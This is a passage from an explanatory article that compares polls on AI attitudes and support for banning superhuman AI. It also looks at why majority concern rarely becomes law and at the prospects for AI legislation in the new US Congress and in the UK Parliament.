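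Small changes in wording can change a poll's result, so *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) compared five surveys. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five, however the question was phrased.

Support for a ban is much less certain, because few pollsters have asked about one. Two polls that did were conducted for campaign groups. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI in autumn 2025, and YouGov asked British adults about it for ControlAI in January 2025. Holmes also cites an Ada Lovelace Institute finding, but it concerns support for an AI regulator rather than a ban.

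| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, US, October 2026 | The speed at which AI is developing | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac, US, September 2026 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% somewhat or very concerned |
| Future of Life Institute, US, autumn 2025 | Whether and when to develop superhuman AI | 64% never, or not until it is proven safe and controllable |
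| YouGov for ControlAI, UK, January 2025 | Outlawing "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% in favour |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, UK | An independent AI regulator | 89% in favour |

AP-NORC asked about pace, and someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want Congress to impose a pause, improve schools or do nothing at all. Quinnipiac's 73 per cent combines people who are "somewhat" concerned with people who are "very" concerned, and only the second group is likely to call a senator. The Future of Life Institute's 64 per cent combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would allow it after proof of safety, a group that could include supporters of strict licensing.

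YouGov's question comes closest to what the bills propose, but "smarter than human" is vague, and the pollster did not tell people that a ban might also remove AI tools they use at work. Support would probably fall if people were told this. Regulation in general gets the largest majorities in polls, which is one reason politicians find it easier to promise than a ban.

### Why concern has not become law

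Majority support often fails to produce a law. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), the political scientists Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared opinion and policy on 39 questions across the American states. Policy matched what most people in a state wanted only about half the time, though more often on subjects that got a lot of public attention.

Gun control is the best-known national example. In April 2013, when around 90 per cent of people polled supported background checks on gun buyers, a bill to extend the checks failed in the Senate with 54 votes, six short of the 60 it needed. Opponents of the bill cared more about it than most supporters did, and voted accordingly.

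Transformer judged that AI, too, did not seem to decide votes in the midterms outside some local races and ballot measures. A senator who ignores the 73 per cent therefore loses little, at least for now. Sanders and Casar are trying to change that by making superintelligence an issue in the 2028 presidential election. Wu (2026) reported in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that progressives in Congress see it as a top priority for the party's potential candidates.

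The people who worry most also disagree about what to do. The Alliance for Secure AI stopped short of endorsing the Sanders–Casar ban. Three weeks before the sponsors released their text, the group's head, Brendan Steinhauser, had called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi, according to Roll Call. Amodei opposes a general pause, Khanna would license frontier models, and Holmes wants one law for the whole economy.

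A senator who asks experts worried about superintelligence what to vote for will hear several answers, and can use the disagreement as a reason to wait. Opponents of legislation don't have this problem because they only need to agree on voting no.

ControlAI has tried to deal with this by increasing its demands gradually. It first asked politicians to sign a statement calling only for binding regulation, and García Martínez writes that staff moved on to the case for a prohibition as politicians came to understand the subject. By September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers had signed the letter supporting Sobel's ban, compared with the 93 from Westminster who had signed the milder statement by May. The group therefore seems to have kept much of its support while asking for much more.

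MPs are also giving the subject more time. They debated AI safety in December 2025, and the opening speaker thanked the campaign group PauseAI for help in preparing (Westminster Brief, *AI Safety*). In November 2026 the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake secured a debate on regulating the most advanced systems, which *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described as the first in the Commons on that subject.

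### What to expect from the new Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress by wide margins in November 2026 and will take control in January. The majority party chairs every committee and decides which bills get a hearing, so members could finally question witnesses about a bill like Sanders and Casar's and amend its text. WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (orders to testify or hand over documents). A committee could use a subpoena to find out why OpenAI took so long to notice the Hugging Face break-in.

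Transformer thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely. But Trump can veto any bill until January 2029. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so supporters would need many Republicans. That is why Casar has talked about a "skinny bill" on recursive self-improvement. Sanders has not lowered his demands. According to Newsweek, he told the Senate in early December that AI was a "national emergency" and again called for a pause and a ban.

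Supporters could also attach a narrow rule to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes and presidents rarely veto. Trump vetoed it in December 2020, partly because it lacked a measure he wanted against social media companies, but Congress overrode him within ten days, by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. A majority that large would probably be much more willing to accept compulsory testing or a duty to report automated AI research than a ban.
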